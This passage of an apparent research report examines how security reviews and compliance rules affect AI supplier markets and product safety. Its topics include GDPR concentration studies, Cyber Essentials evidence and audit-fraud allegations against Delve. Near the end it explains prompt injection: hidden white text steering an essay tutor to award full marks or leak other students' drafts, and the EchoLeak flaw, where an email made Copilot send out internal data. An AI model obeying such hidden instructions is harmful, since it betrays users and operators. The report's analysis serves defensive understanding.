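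The figures for individual tasks fit that explanation. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages in the patient portal, 77% got it only from their record supplier, and 67% did so for discharge summaries. But 83% of those with a chatbot for patients got it only from other sources, as did 73% of those using AI to help read medical images. A chatbot that talks to patients surely needs at least as much vetting as a tool that drafts summaries for staff. If a finished security review were the main reason to buy from the record supplier, hospitals should have preferred that supplier for both. Integration explains the difference better, though some record suppliers may not have had a good chatbot to sell in 2025.

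After adjusting for size, finances and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that Epic's customers were about 40 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to use AI from their records supplier. Epic's customers were also about as likely as other hospitals to use AI from outside suppliers, so they seem to have added Epic's tools to outside tools more often than they replaced them. But the survey only counts whether a hospital used a source, so a hospital that spends nearly its whole AI budget with Epic and the rest with a start-up would still count as using outside AI.

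Redesign Health, a venture firm, came closer to measuring spending when it surveyed 112 leaders of health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) that use Epic. On average, they gave Epic 57% of their budget for clinical and administrative software. Some 71% called their organisations "Epic-first". Ease of integration was the main reason for their approach to buying, named by 74% of all respondents, followed by the value of a single platform, a preference for standardisation, and the staff available to do the work. Neither security nor privacy was among the leading answers.

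About half of respondents said that an outside product must promise a "significantly higher" return than Epic's, and only 18% held both to the same standard. Still, 64% said they were likely to buy from a new start-up, compared with 76% for established outside companies. Redesign Health has a stake in this result because it looks for health companies to back. Respondents can also say they are likely to buy without committing to anything, so the higher return they require from outside products is probably the better guide to what happens when a start-up competes directly with Epic.

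In a 2025 Healthcare Financial Management Association survey of 233 health systems, almost 80% said that an existing supplier, or an AI company partnered with one, would have an advantage in winning a trial. Nearly as many were more comfortable sharing data with an existing supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. A DOTmed commentary links this preference to vetting more directly. It reports that nearly half of respondents to a survey by CHIME, an association of health technology executives, ranked AI built into the health record as critical, and attributes this to the security controls and compliance processes that such tools can inherit. The commentary argues for built-in AI, so its explanation deserves some caution.

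Hospitals also have a sound security reason to keep their list of suppliers short. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Moody's looked at the healthcare organisations it rates that had suffered a cyber incident since 2020 and found that 59% were reached through an outside supplier, compared with 40% across all sectors. But the company that supplies a hospital's record system is also an outside supplier, and it holds far more patient data than a firm that sells a scheduling tool.

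Each additional supplier also takes up staff time long after the review. The AI company Qventus surveyed about 60 technology leaders at health systems, and about half said they spent between 11% and 25% of their department's capacity on managing, connecting and installing suppliers' products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026). Another 17% spent between 26% and 50%. Smaller hospitals don't have less of this work per supplier, so it should burden them most. Richwine and colleagues found some sign of this. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were about 7 percentage points less likely than others to get generative AI from an outside supplier, while hospitals in larger systems were about 10 points more likely than independent ones.

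A hospital that trusts its record supplier may test the supplier's AI less carefully. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study in which hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to report local tests than those using their record supplier's models. Richer hospitals were also more likely to report testing, so trust may not fully explain the difference. A record supplier's model can perform poorly. Wachter cites University of Michigan research in which an early sepsis model from Epic, a record supplier, raised more than 100 false alarms for every patient who had sepsis.

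Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks hospitals now accept worse tools for convenience. One administrator told him that a health system would take an Epic tool it graded B over an outside tool it graded A-minus. Epic has sold some AI tools as a bundle at a single price, undercutting many start-ups. It also announces products six to twelve months early, which leads customers to wait. Wachter advises three companies that may compete with Epic, but he says Epic won most of its market by having the best product.

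*A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) describes the barriers facing smaller suppliers as nearly insurmountable. That is too strong for AI tools, since 85% of hospitals using generative AI in 2025 got at least some of it from an outside supplier. It may be true of whole record systems, because replacing one disrupts everything a hospital does.

That share could fall. The most common use of AI in 2025 was the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note, and 73% of all hospitals had one. The survey ended in October 2025, and Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026) reports that Epic released its own scribe the following February. Michael Hasselberg of Nebraska Medicine told Axios that many health systems were cutting back on outside suppliers, and that building tools in-house had never been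 easier for those with their own data specialists.

Qventus, however, found that the share of leaders who would wait for a record supplier's AI feature fell from 52% in 2025 to 22% in 2026. In 2026, though, Qventus asked leaders to choose between waiting 18 months and buying an outside product that would arrive in three months with a guaranteed return. Few start-ups can make that offer, and Qventus itself sells outside products.

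Both trends could be real if hospitals buy from start-ups now and return to their health record supplier later. DHInsights describes "bridge vendors", small suppliers whose products hospitals use until the main platform has its own version. For example, the record supplier Epic invested in Abridge, a start-up that makes an ambient scribe, and connected the scribe to its record system. This let Abridge promise hospitals an easier installation than most of its competitors could. Within about two years, Epic had announced its own scribe.

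## Measured effects of compliance rules on market concentration

To measure how a compliance rule changes buyers' choice of suppliers, researchers need to observe the same buyers before and after the rule takes effect. Surveys of companies and hospitals show only where buyers get their AI. The best evidence of this kind comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on May 25, 2018. The GDPR made websites answerable for the suppliers they used, and outsiders can see which suppliers a website uses.

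### How a website resembles a university

A news site usually relies on outside firms to sell its advertising, count its visitors and play its videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each of these firms and often sends an identifier that the GDPR treats as personal data. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that a website must make sure its suppliers handle this data lawfully. If they don't, the website may share responsibility, and users can sue it. Fines can reach €20m or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A university that gives its students' essays to Redpen has a similar worry, because it will share the blame if Redpen loses them.

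The two cases also differ. A website can drop a supplier by deleting some code, while a university is usually tied to a contract for years. Websites use many suppliers, sometimes several for the same job, but a university probably wants only one writing tutor.

Most importantly, the GDPR did not require suppliers to pass a review before websites could use them. Its effects can therefore show whether buyers turn to large suppliers when they become answerable for a supplier's conduct, but they reveal little about whether a $2m application keeps small suppliers out. In 2018, unknown suppliers also had no widely recognised GDPR certificate to show customers, so those effects can't show whether a certificate brings the benefit that defenders of vetting expect.

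### The week after enforcement

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. After removing duplicates and sites that never loaded, they had 27,303 sites. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded which suppliers the page contacted. They scanned the sites just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018.

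The average website used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. Three-quarters of the fall had happened by the second scan, on May 25–28. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose 17% over the same week.

| Type of supplier | Index before | Index one week after | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
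| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The index is as low as 146, a level that indicates almost no concentration, because it counts Google's products as separate suppliers. Together, those products made up 28.8% of all links between websites and suppliers before the deadline and 31.9% a week after it. Counted as one company, Google alone would add 829 points to the index before the deadline and 1,018 after, an increase of almost 190. That puts the market near the US threshold for moderate concentration. Facebook's share rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Among the remaining suppliers, concentration fell by 6%.

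Google and Facebook gained market share because their competitors lost more customers than they did. The proportion of websites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Johnson and colleagues also found that websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. However, in "native" advertising, a small category of ads designed to look like articles, websites usually dropped the market leader, Taboola, and concentration fell in the first week.

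### How the researchers identified the effect

Ideally, researchers would compare these websites with similar ones that the GDPR did not affect. Such a group is hard to find, because the law covers foreign websites that target people in the EU, and Peukert and colleagues found that even websites with no legal link to the EU cut back. Johnson and colleagues instead compared each website with itself:

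yᵢₜ = μ + θᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

The variable yᵢₜ is the number of suppliers that website i used t weeks after the deadline, and μ is the average before the deadline. The term θᵢ represents lasting differences between websites, such as a newspaper always using more suppliers than a town council. The term λₜ is the average change since the first scan, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

λₜ measures the effect of the GDPR only if nothing else was changing websites' use of suppliers at the same time. Over a single week this is a reasonable assumption. The fall was abrupt, and it affected every type of supplier except those that help websites comply with privacy law. Supplier use had grown by about 6% in the previous year, so the existing trend pointed the other way. Over six months the assumption is much weaker, and Johnson and colleagues accordingly put most weight on the first week.

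One study scanned websites only once before the GDPR deadline, so it could not rule out that some had already cut back on suppliers, which would make its estimate of the drop too low. Peukert and colleagues had a full year of earlier data, which shows supplier use rising until the GDPR took effect. They also found no significant change among piracy websites, which already operate in a legal grey area and have little reason to follow privacy law. A technical change across the whole web is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop elsewhere.

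### A larger panel and a smaller effect

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. When the GDPR took effect, websites based in the EU with EU audiences cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 7.6%, while those with neither an EU base nor an EU audience cut theirs by 2.2%.

Google gained the most market share, but its overall share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. The concentration index rose by 16 points, or 1.7%, from 951. Google gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players and 0.4 in web content delivery. Other winners included Cloudflare and two smaller specialists in data security and consent, so the law also created business for newer kinds of supplier. The biggest losers included several of Google's advertising competitors, such as AppNexus and LiveRamp. Batikas, Bechtold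 and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version that most firms lost share, but the published results show no significant change for the average firm other than Google.

A 1.7% rise in concentration is a tenth of what Johnson and colleagues found. Their figures still show a gain of about three points when Google is counted as one company, so that choice doesn't explain the gap. The location of the scans probably matters more, because Peukert and colleagues used data collected from California, where a website might show visitors a version with its usual suppliers. They also estimated the change from trends fitted to six months of later data, which would smooth out a sharp drop that lasted only a few weeks. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

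Less popular websites made most of the cuts, while the thousand most visited sites changed little. If the same holds for vetting, small colleges and school districts should be the quickest to drop unfamiliar suppliers, because they have the fewest staff to vet them.

### Why the effect faded

By December 2018, the average website in Johnson and colleagues' panel used as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and overall concentration had also returned to its earlier level. Advertising was the main exception among the large categories. Websites still used 6.3% fewer advertising suppliers than before, and that market was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators had criticised advertising suppliers more than any others.

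By the end of the year, websites had restored only a third of the links to suppliers they had dropped. Most of the recovery came from websites connecting to suppliers they had not used before. Ordinary growth of 6% a year would explain about a fifth of the recovery.

Weak enforcement may explain some of the rest. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100m and Amazon €35m. Johnson and colleagues also examined two later events that made fines seem more likely, a revision of the industry's consent rules in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Each time, websites used fewer suppliers and concentration rose. A university's security office enforces its own rules at every purchase, so any similar effect of vetting should last longer.

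### App exits and new apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third, and the rate of new entries fell by 47%.

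The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so their departure can't have changed market shares much. The drop in new apps matters more. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so some of the missing apps would have had many users. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%, assuming the law removes good and bad apps at random.

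A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused much of the decline. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar collapse.

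Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, which is a serious objection to the figures on exits. Their case is stronger for new apps, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, and Google's removals can't explain that. However, entry had started to fall before the deadline. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing.

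In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are direct evidence that the law deterred some entry, but they can't show how much of the 47% fall in entry it caused.

Data on start-up investment provide weaker evidence. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) charts deals by US investors from 2014 to 2020. These investors' monthly deals with EU ventures fell from about 80 to 50, while their monthly deals with US ventures rose from about 200 to 350. Many other factors could have affected investment over those six years.

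### Why large suppliers gained share

Compliance costs are the explanation closest to the argument about fixed costs of review, but they fit the website evidence poorly, because nearly all the suppliers that websites dropped were still operating. The largest supplier to leave websites with mainly EU audiences had served only 101 of them. Estimates of the law's overall cost are also modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and another that estimated a 0.1% to 0.6% rise in production costs, although it concludes that small firms bore more of the burden. Costs are a better explanation for apps, whose developers had to do the compliance work themselves.

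Fear of liability better fits how the websites behaved. Fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a website with few EU visitors risked a large fine for little EU business. Such sites cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly EU visitors. Concentration also rose by 19% among suppliers likely to use personal data, compared with 6% among other suppliers. A website owner worried about fines might well keep Google, expecting it to have good lawyers or expecting regulators to pursue it first.

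In an earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) modelled the effect of expected fines on a website's choice of suppliers:

profit = (1 − φ − 0.04α)·R − supplier fees

In the model, a website believes it has some chance of being fined 4% of its revenue. If that chance is 10%, the expected fine is 0.4% of revenue. This slightly reduces the value of the extra revenue from each supplier, so the suppliers with the highest costs lose their customers first and the market becomes more concentrated. The chance of a fine is the same whichever suppliers the website uses, so concentration can rise even if nobody thinks small suppliers are riskier. Any such belief would presumably add to the effect.

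Websites may also have kept Google because its products were better. A site that has to choose between two advertising suppliers will keep the one that earns it more. Nobody observed prices or quality in this market, but quality alone doesn't readily explain why concentration rose so much more where suppliers used personal data, unless Google's advantage was also greatest there.

The effect of Google's response to the law is harder to separate from these causes. Google brought several advertising suppliers under its own GDPR compliance contracts, which may have made it a safer choice. But neither Google nor Facebook joined the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent in 2018, so websites had to do extra work to keep using them. Peukert and colleagues suggest that Google could also gain because one consent request can cover many of its services. Johnson and colleagues found little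 sign of this among websites, since concentration rose by 25 points whether or not a site used a consent tool.

On balance, the website evidence suggests that liability and product quality contribute more to market concentration than the cost of compliance does. A cheap review might therefore not be enough for Redpen to compete with Google. A university could still prefer Google if the university remains answerable for Redpen's mistakes and can't judge how likely they are.

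### The missing evidence on AI vetting

No published study appears to have measured how FedRAMP, school vetting or company security reviews changed entry or market shares among AI suppliers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how the cost of switching suppliers interacts with compliance, but does not measure the effect on competition. Early comparisons around the April 2021 announcement of the EU's AI Act found that AI start-up formation in the EU fell relative to the United States, but found no significant change in approvals of AI medical devices. Both comparisons concern a proposed law, which may affect investors and founders quite differently from a buyer's questionnaire.

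AI makes such studies harder. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, the creation of small firms rose most in places that already had a lot of AI activity, while fewer large firms entered there. A researcher who simply compared the number of start-ups before and after a 2025 vetting reform could easily credit the reform with growth that was happening anyway.

FedRAMP 20x, which removed the need for a sponsor, offers a chance to do better. Researchers could compare small suppliers' share of federal spending with their share of private spending on the same kinds of product:

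effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

The estimated effect of the new route is the change in small suppliers' share of federal purchases after it opened, minus the change in their share of private purchases over the same period. If their share of spending on writing tools rises from 5% to 12% among agencies and from 20% to 24% among companies, the estimated effect is 7 − 4 = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the private change removes the effect of changes in AI that affected both markets equally.

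The comparison would need several years of earlier data to show that the two shares had been moving together. It would also need spending data by product and a fixed definition of "small", which the published FedRAMP figures lack. If federal approval also helped suppliers win private customers, the estimate would be too low. But unlike a study of approved suppliers, the comparison would capture the effect of firms that never applied under the old process, because their absence would show up in the earlier federal share.

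Schools could run a cleaner experiment by setting the order of routine reviews by lottery. New York City could have done this in 2023, when it had scores of products waiting for review. Every product would still have had to pass before schools could use it. A year later, researchers could compare small suppliers reviewed early with small suppliers reviewed late, and do the same for large ones. If delay hurt small suppliers more, the gap between early and late suppliers in school customers or survival would be wider among small suppliers. However, a lottery would measure only the effect of waiting and would miss any supplier that saw the questionnaire and never applied.

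## Whether passing a review means a product is safer

Shutting out some small suppliers may be justified if the products that pass a review are safer. A review could improve safety by screening out careless suppliers or by pushing suppliers to fix weaknesses before they apply. It could also do neither and only produce paperwork for the purchasing office.

If reviews screen suppliers well, those that pass should have fewer breaches than those that fail, even if no supplier changed anything to pass. If reviews lead to improvements, a supplier's breaches should fall after its review, and by more than those of similar unreviewed suppliers. If reviews only produce documents, neither difference should appear, and reports on very different suppliers may look alike.

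Researchers need a lot of data to tell whether reviewed suppliers are safer than unreviewed ones, because serious breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of unreviewed suppliers and 1% of reviewed suppliers have a serious breach each year. A study would need to follow about 2,300 suppliers in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. FedRAMP lists only about 500 services in total. Suppliers also have little reason to publicise a failed review or a small breach.

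### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the British government launched in 2014. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for the government's technology department (DSIT), describes the certificate's five groups of basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, has its board sign off the answers, and sends them to an assessor. The "Plus" version adds outside tests of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. In 2025 the basic certificate cost a small organisation a few hundred pounds, a tiny fraction of the cost of FedRAMP approval.

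The evaluation cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In an October 2024 speech, the UK cybersecurity minister said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim.

Part of this gap must come from careful organisations choosing to join. Suppose careful organisations make one claim a year for every 100 policies, careless ones make five, and certification has no effect on claims. If every certified organisation were careful and every uncertified one careless, the certified group would still make 80% fewer claims. If half the uncertified organisations were careful too, the gap would shrink to 67%. Self-selection could explain the whole difference only if careful organisations are several times safer and nearly all those that join are careful. The scheme probably prevents some claims, but these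 figures don't show how many.

Some organisations had little choice about joining. In a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. The 80% figure does not separate these firms from the rest. Comparing claims from them alone would be more persuasive, although firms that win government work may differ from others in their finances and staff.

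Differences in how organisations get insurance may also make the certificate look more effective than it is. Certified organisations get cyber insurance at no extra cost, while uncertified organisations with the same policy presumably chose to buy it. Firms that expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance, and firms that got it free may forget they have it and so not claim.

It is also unclear whether the newer figure measures the effect of the certificate. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports the 92% reduction for organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", and many organisations have those controls but no certificate. In a 2023 government survey cited by DSIT, 20% of businesses reported following all five groups of controls, yet The Record reports that under 1% of eligible organisations have a certificate. If the comparison is between organisations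 with and without the controls, it suggests that the controls work but doesn't show whether anyone needs to check them.

There is good evidence for the controls themselves. In 2015 Such and colleagues examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. Their 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms had weaker results. The controls fully dealt with 69% of the 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one firm and partly dealt with another 29%. An organisation still has to apply the controls every day, including during the eleven months after the assessor leaves.

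The evidence that certification makes organisations improve is weaker. Among certificate holders, 76% said they had taken further precautions beyond the controls, and 88% said the scheme had improved their understanding of how to reduce risk. But most thought they would probably have adopted the controls without the scheme, and organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their understanding. DSIT's consultants suspected that the uncertified group was overconfident, which is plausible because some certificate holders had discovered unexpected weaknesses while getting certified.

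The consultants could not match the two groups closely. Certification firms emailed the survey to their own customers, and some may not have sent it. Telephone interviewers contacted 8,845 organisations without a certificate and got 491 responses. The consultants had considered following organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, which would have been a much better test of improvement, but chose to compare two groups because it was quicker.

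Even a perfect study of Cyber Essentials would only partly answer a university's questions about Redpen, because the controls protect an organisation's own computers and accounts. Redpen could update every laptop on time and still sell a writing tutor that shows one student's essay to another.

### Other certificates and breaches

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and many large buyers accept it in place of a SOC 2 report. It requires an organisation to identify its risks and run a system for dealing with them, so two certified companies can have different protections. DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%. Even at the lower figure, buyers can't safely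 assume that a company with ISO 27001, the more expensive certificate, has all the basic controls in place.

No sound public study appears to have compared breach rates for suppliers with and without SOC 2 reports. The closest good study concerns American hospitals, which could earn federal payments by attesting that they used electronic records properly and had assessed their security risks. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed.

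Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental leaks by their own staff increased at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and deliberate misuse by staff. The early increase in leaks may mean that hospitals became better at noticing them, or that staff made mistakes with unfamiliar systems. Because the study compares changes over time as well as levels, a lasting difference between careful and careless hospitals can't explain the result. However, the hospitals vouched for themselves, and a review by a sceptical outsider might do more.

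A certificate can also attract less trustworthy firms. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) checked websites that displayed privacy seals against independent data on website safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe doing little to verify what sites told it. A famous shop gains almost nothing from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a great deal. If both can get the seal easily, the dubious site has more reason to apply. A demanding test reverses this because a careless firm has to spend more to pass it. This difference in rigour may explain why Cyber Essentials seems to attract careful organisations, though its basic level also relies heavily on applicants' own statements.

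If careless rivals can buy the same report without doing the security work, a small supplier with good security, such as Redpen, pays for a certificate that buyers have good reason to ignore. Those buyers then choose well-known suppliers instead.

### Assessors paid by the firms they assess

A supplier that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays the accountant, but its customers rely on the result. ComplianceHub, a trade site, points out that the buyer of a compliance report does not always bear the risk if the report is wrong. Redpen wants a clean report quickly, while its insurance customer, which isn't the accountant's client, wants an accurate one. An accountant known for finding problems may lose business to one who isn't.

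The accountant's own costs add to the temptation. Suppose a proper examination takes $10,000 of staff time and a cursory one takes $2,000, so cutting corners saves k = $8,000. If the chance of being caught is c and the loss on being caught is L, honest work pays only when

c·L ≥ k

If buyers or regulators catch one bad report in a hundred, L has to be at least $800,000. A large accounting firm could easily lose that much in other business after a scandal. A small firm that does little except SOC 2 reports may not have that much to lose, and its owners may be able to start again under another name.

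Buyers who understand this may accept reports only from well-known auditors. This gives them some protection, but well-known auditors usually charge more, which raises the fixed cost of review for Redpen. The buyers' preference also gives established auditors the same advantage over new ones that established software suppliers have over Redpen.

A scheme can be reliable even when organisations pay for their own assessments. Organisations seeking a Cyber Essentials certificate do so and can choose among more than 340 certification firms, but the scheme's concrete questions leave assessors less room for generous judgement than a SOC 2 examination, in which the supplier describes its own controls. Clients also pay FedRAMP's third-party assessors, but an agency and FedRAMP's own office have traditionally reviewed the assessors' work before approving a product, whereas most customers who rely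 on SOC 2 see only the finished report.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute over the start-up Delve made these concerns much more specific. Two MIT students founded the company in 2023. It sells software that helps firms prepare for SOC 2 and other audits, and it can introduce them to an auditor. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that investors soon valued it at $300m.

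In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 an anonymous writer whose company had used Delve analyzed the leaked files in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleging that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions itself, supplied false evidence, and relied on audit firms that signed whatever they received.

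DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak. One stock sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about company policies appeared in 492. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and verdict before the customer had described its system or signed anything.

The reports' shared conclusions are harder to explain than their stock sentences. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months. In all 259, the auditor could not test whether departing customers' data was deleted because no customer had left. None of the companies had changed any important staff roles. None had reported a security incident either, and the incident finding was missing the same word in every report.

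This would be unlikely if auditors had examined each company separately. If every company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. At a more realistic 95%, it would be about two in a million. Many of these companies were young software firms, which commonly lose customers.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the main allegations. The company said that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It said overlapping language was normal because most compliance companies offer a fixed set of controls based on the same standards. It described its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and said other companies in the industry provide such templates too.

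This is a reasonable defence of identical descriptions of controls, since two companies can promise to delete data in the same words. But the defence does not explain why drafts would include identical results of tests that no one had yet performed. Because the leaked files were drafts, an auditor could have done the tests and rewritten the conclusions later. The final reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether this happened. Without them, the leak is strong evidence that Delve prepared conclusions in advance and weaker evidence that auditors never checked them.

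DeepDelver is not a neutral source, because the writer's company knowingly adopted policies that misdescribed its security and didn't tell its customers, but its account of the purchase is revealing. Delve first quoted $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the company threatened to go elsewhere, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver says the company only ever got an automated scan.

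Some buyers never read the finished SOC 2 report. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send. Vetting worked for those buyers because they followed up on the report with questions of their own. This takes staff who know what to ask, and the universities that Kelso and colleagues studied already had too few.

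Delve's second reply was more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown too quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some auditors from its network, offering customers free new audits and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal files and used them in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, how the writer got the reports has little bearing on what they contain.

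By early April, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its public directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Inc. named Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the customers moving to competitors. Delve, which claimed more than 1,700 customers, said it was staying in business. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on a bad certificate may be legally liable for it. A start-up like Redpen could have paid Delve in good faith and then had to tell every university that its report was worthless.

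### Security incidents at two Delve customers

Two companies that had used Delve soon had serious security incidents. One was LiteLLM, which makes software that gives programmers access to many AI models. On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of the software on PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download. The versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

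The other company was Context AI. In April the web-hosting company Vercel, which employed a Context AI user, disclosed that attackers had reached its systems through a compromise at Context AI. Reed says in a personal blog post, *The Vercel Breach Wasn't About Vercel*, that Context AI and LiteLLM had both obtained their certifications through Delve, that the certifications were in force at the time, and that both companies have since left Delve.

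Reed concludes that the certificates prevented nothing. The two incidents show that a certified company can suffer a bad breach, but they can't show that Delve's customers were less safe than other companies. Companies with impeccable audits suffer bad breaches too. If one company in a hundred had a serious incident each year, Delve's 1,700 customers would have about 17 a year even with perfect audits.

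A thorough audit might still have helped LiteLLM. After the attack, the company rebuilt its software release system, isolating the system's parts from one another and adding stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). A SOC 2 auditor can ask how a company controls changes to its software, and a careful one could have recommended similar precautions. Nobody has shown whether an auditor asked LiteLLM about this, or whether the new precautions would have stopped the attack.

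### What standard reviews leave out

Even a perfect SOC 2 report would omit much of what could go wrong with a writing tutor.

| Possible failure at Redpen | What a standard review usually covers |
|---|---|
| A thief copies stored essays | Encryption, access controls and penetration tests |
| Redpen trains a model on essays without permission | Terms of the data privacy agreement |
| The tutor invents a source or gives bad advice | Little or nothing |
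| Hidden text in an essay makes the tutor disobey its instructions | Covered only if the tester looks for it |
| The tutor emails a draft to the wrong person | Who may give the tutor access to email, but rarely how it uses that access |

Hidden instructions are a particular problem because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. A student could use white text on a white page to tell the tutor to award full marks. If the tutor can also open other students' drafts, the student might use hidden text to request those. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the tutor has permission to read everything involved.

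Incumbents have the same weakness. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could send internal data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Many companies had presumably approved Copilot partly because Microsoft had already passed their reviews, but those reviews would have examined little that was relevant to this flaw.

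When a new feature is covered by its product's existing approval, that approval is therefore a weaker guarantee for an AI feature than for ordinary software. A new calendar in an approved office package mostly raises the same questions about storage and access as the rest of the package, but an AI assistant that reads every email can combine information in ways that earlier reviewers did not consider.

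This gap is larger for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. A conventional review checks whether the agent's account has too many permissions, but it doesn't usually check whether an agent with sensible permissions will delete the wrong folder or send out a confidential file after following instructions on a web page. Buyers can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can reach and requiring a person to approve risky actions, but a questionnaire about the supplier's passwords won't prompt them to take these steps.

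Testing behaviour is also harder than testing encryption, because the same question can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next. If a tester submits 300 ordinary essays and finds no invented sources, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a product that handles 100,000 essays a term would invent sources for 1,000 of them. The calculation doesn't help with prompt injection, because an attacker will search for the one message that works.

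Results also go out of date quickly. Redpen's developer may change the underlying model several times between annual reviews, and each change can alter the tutor's advice without affecting where Redpen stores the essays. By the time a university reads a Type 2 report, the developer may already have replaced the model that was in use during the audit.

### Standards written for AI

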